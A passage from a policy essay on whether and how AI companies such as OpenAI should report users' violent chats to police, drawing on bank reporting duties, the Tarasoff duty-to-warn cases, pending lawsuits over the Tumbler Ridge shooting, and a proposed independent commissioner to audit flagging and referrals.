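The customer can do very little, and knows only that his card has stopped working. Telling him about the report may be a crime, known as tipping off. If the bank has asked the National Crime Agency for consent to a payment, it may have to hold the money for seven working days, and for another 31 days or more if the agency refuses. Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, sued HSBC for more than $300 million after it delayed his payments and reported him. He lost in 2012 because the court accepted that the bank's staff had genuinely suspected him. Parliament has since protected banks from such claims if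 they report in good faith.

AI companies would have even more trouble with such a duty. Many users say violent things, and for a good number of them there is a more than fanciful possibility that they mean it. If fear of prison led the reviewers in the earlier invented example to dismiss only 90% of the false flags instead of 99%, they would report about 10,000 harmless conversations instead of 1,000. A weak report about money can still help detectives trace a fraudster's accounts two years later, but a weak report about a threat is useful only if somebody reads it in time, which would be harder with 10,000 harmless reports to sort through.

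One part of the banking system worth copying is that every report goes to a single national agency, which can set a standard form, notice when several companies report the same person, and count the reports. OpenAI's report about a man in Leeds currently goes to the FBI, and it is not clear that anyone in Britain counts such reports.

### Suing the company afterwards

Legislators can also do nothing and let the courts decide who should have warned whom. American courts began to do this with therapists.

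In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They thought he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

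In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. The psychologist in that case had called the police, so by the court's reasoning a report like OpenAI's might not always be enough.

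The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. OpenAI would reply that it is not a therapist, although many people use ChatGPT as one. It would also cite a later case, in which a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood without saying which. Within a day he killed a boy. In 1980 the same court held that the county had owed no duty to warn, because there was no identifiable victim. In 1985 California passed a statute that limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person. These rules would be difficult to apply to a chatbot user who talks about shooting up a school without naming one.

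A duty to warn may not save lives. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and reported in 2014 that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. This could be because therapists avoid dangerous patients or patients stop confiding in them. Murder rates vary between states for many other reasons, so one study of this kind shouldn't settle the matter.

In 2006 the Supreme Court of Canada held that people who host a party do not normally owe a duty to someone a drunken guest later injures on the road. It distinguished hosts from bars, which profit from selling alcohol and can be liable. A judge could compare OpenAI to a bar, since it sells a service, monitors its customers and had banned this one. OpenAI could answer that a bartender sees the customer stagger to his car, while its reviewers only read messages, eight months before the attack.

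Several plaintiffs are now testing these arguments in lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In March, the mother of a girl whom the killer shot and gravely wounded sued OpenAI in British Columbia, alleging that the company knew the killer was planning an attack with many victims. Other families have sued in California, alleging that OpenAI failed to act on warnings from its own safety staff. The province of British Columbia brought its claim on 21 September 2026. The courts have yet to decide what OpenAI's staff understood at the time and whether the law required them to act.

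Because of the litigation, the court in California is due to release the killer's chats on 8 December, which no regulator has achieved. Outsiders will then be able to compare the messages with the company's judgment that they did not show credible and imminent planning. They will have to remember that the reviewers did not know what the killer would go on to do.

As a substitute for legislation, though, lawsuits have the same fault as the penalties for banks, because a company that fears only lawsuits will report more people. A family that has lost a child can find a lawyer and may win a great deal of money, but a novelist whom the police questioned briefly has hardly any damages to claim and may never discover who reported him. The courts also take years, and they can set a threshold only for the kind of case that somebody brings.

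### A commissioner without warrants

The 1985 Act combined ministers' warrants with a Commissioner who checked a sample of them. For AI companies, Parliament could drop the warrants and keep the Commissioner. OpenAI would scan, review and refer conversations as it does now, and an independent inspector would examine the results.

She would need access to every stage. She would check the list of things the software looks for and ask why each is on it. She would read random samples of the flags that reviewers dismissed and the flags they upheld. There are few enough British referrals to the police that she could read them all, along with a note from the police on what they found. She would publish the totals and the rate of false alarms each year. She could also order the company to correct a practice, or the police to delete a chat they should not hold.

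If she read 400 randomly chosen bans, she could estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. She would learn almost nothing about missed attackers from a sample, because they are much harder to find. In the invented example, the reviewers wrongly dismissed one dangerous conversation among roughly 99,000 harmless ones, so if she read 1,000 of the dismissed flags, she would have about a 1% chance of finding it. She would do better to ask, after each serious attack, whether the attacker had used a chatbot and what the company had done.

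Anyone who suspected that a company had reported him could complain to her. She would have to tell people more than the 1985 Tribunal did. Once the police had closed the case, she could tell the novelist that OpenAI had reported him, what it had sent and whether it had followed its rules. She could also tell people who had not complained, since most of those affected would have no reason to complain.

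There are two serious objections to relying on an inspector. The first is that she would come too late to help anyone the police had already visited, whereas a judge might have stopped the company from reporting them. The second is that she would be another official reading private conversations, many of them by people who had done nothing wrong. The company could remove names before she saw the samples, but a long chat often identifies its author anyway. She would need a strict rule against passing what she read to the police, except perhaps to save a life.

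Her approval would also not make up for secret rules. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Liberty* that the Commissioner's approval did not make up for them. Parliament would have to put the threshold for referrals in a statute or a public code, so that she could check the company against something other than its own policy.

No existing body does all of this. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner has the most suitable methods, including inspections and published figures, but he oversees surveillance by public authorities and does not inspect a company's monitoring of its own customers. The data protection regulator can carry out compulsory audits of companies and hear complaints, and could probably already examine OpenAI's human review. But it has no duty to do so regularly or to publish how many users each company reports.

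Canada's Digital Safety Commission would come closest, if Parliament creates it. It would have inspectors, figures on companies' reports to the police and a procedure for the public to make submissions. However, submissions about a company's conduct must concern harmful content or behaviour, or its measures to comply with the Act. The bill does not limit reporting users to the police, so a user whom OpenAI wrongly reported might have no grounds for a submission.

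The Commission may also lack independence. The cabinet would appoint its three to five members for renewable terms of up to five years, though it could remove them only for cause. A member seeking reappointment might hesitate to criticise a policy that ministers liked. In November, OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, asked the heritage committee to strengthen the Commission's independence and build rights protections into the safety plans (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

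MPs should also look at what happens to the chats that inspectors collect. Section 114 of the bill would require the Commission to treat a user's conversation as confidential if the company had agreed with the user to keep it confidential. Whether an official could disclose what somebody had told ChatGPT would depend partly on OpenAI's terms of service, which OpenAI can change.
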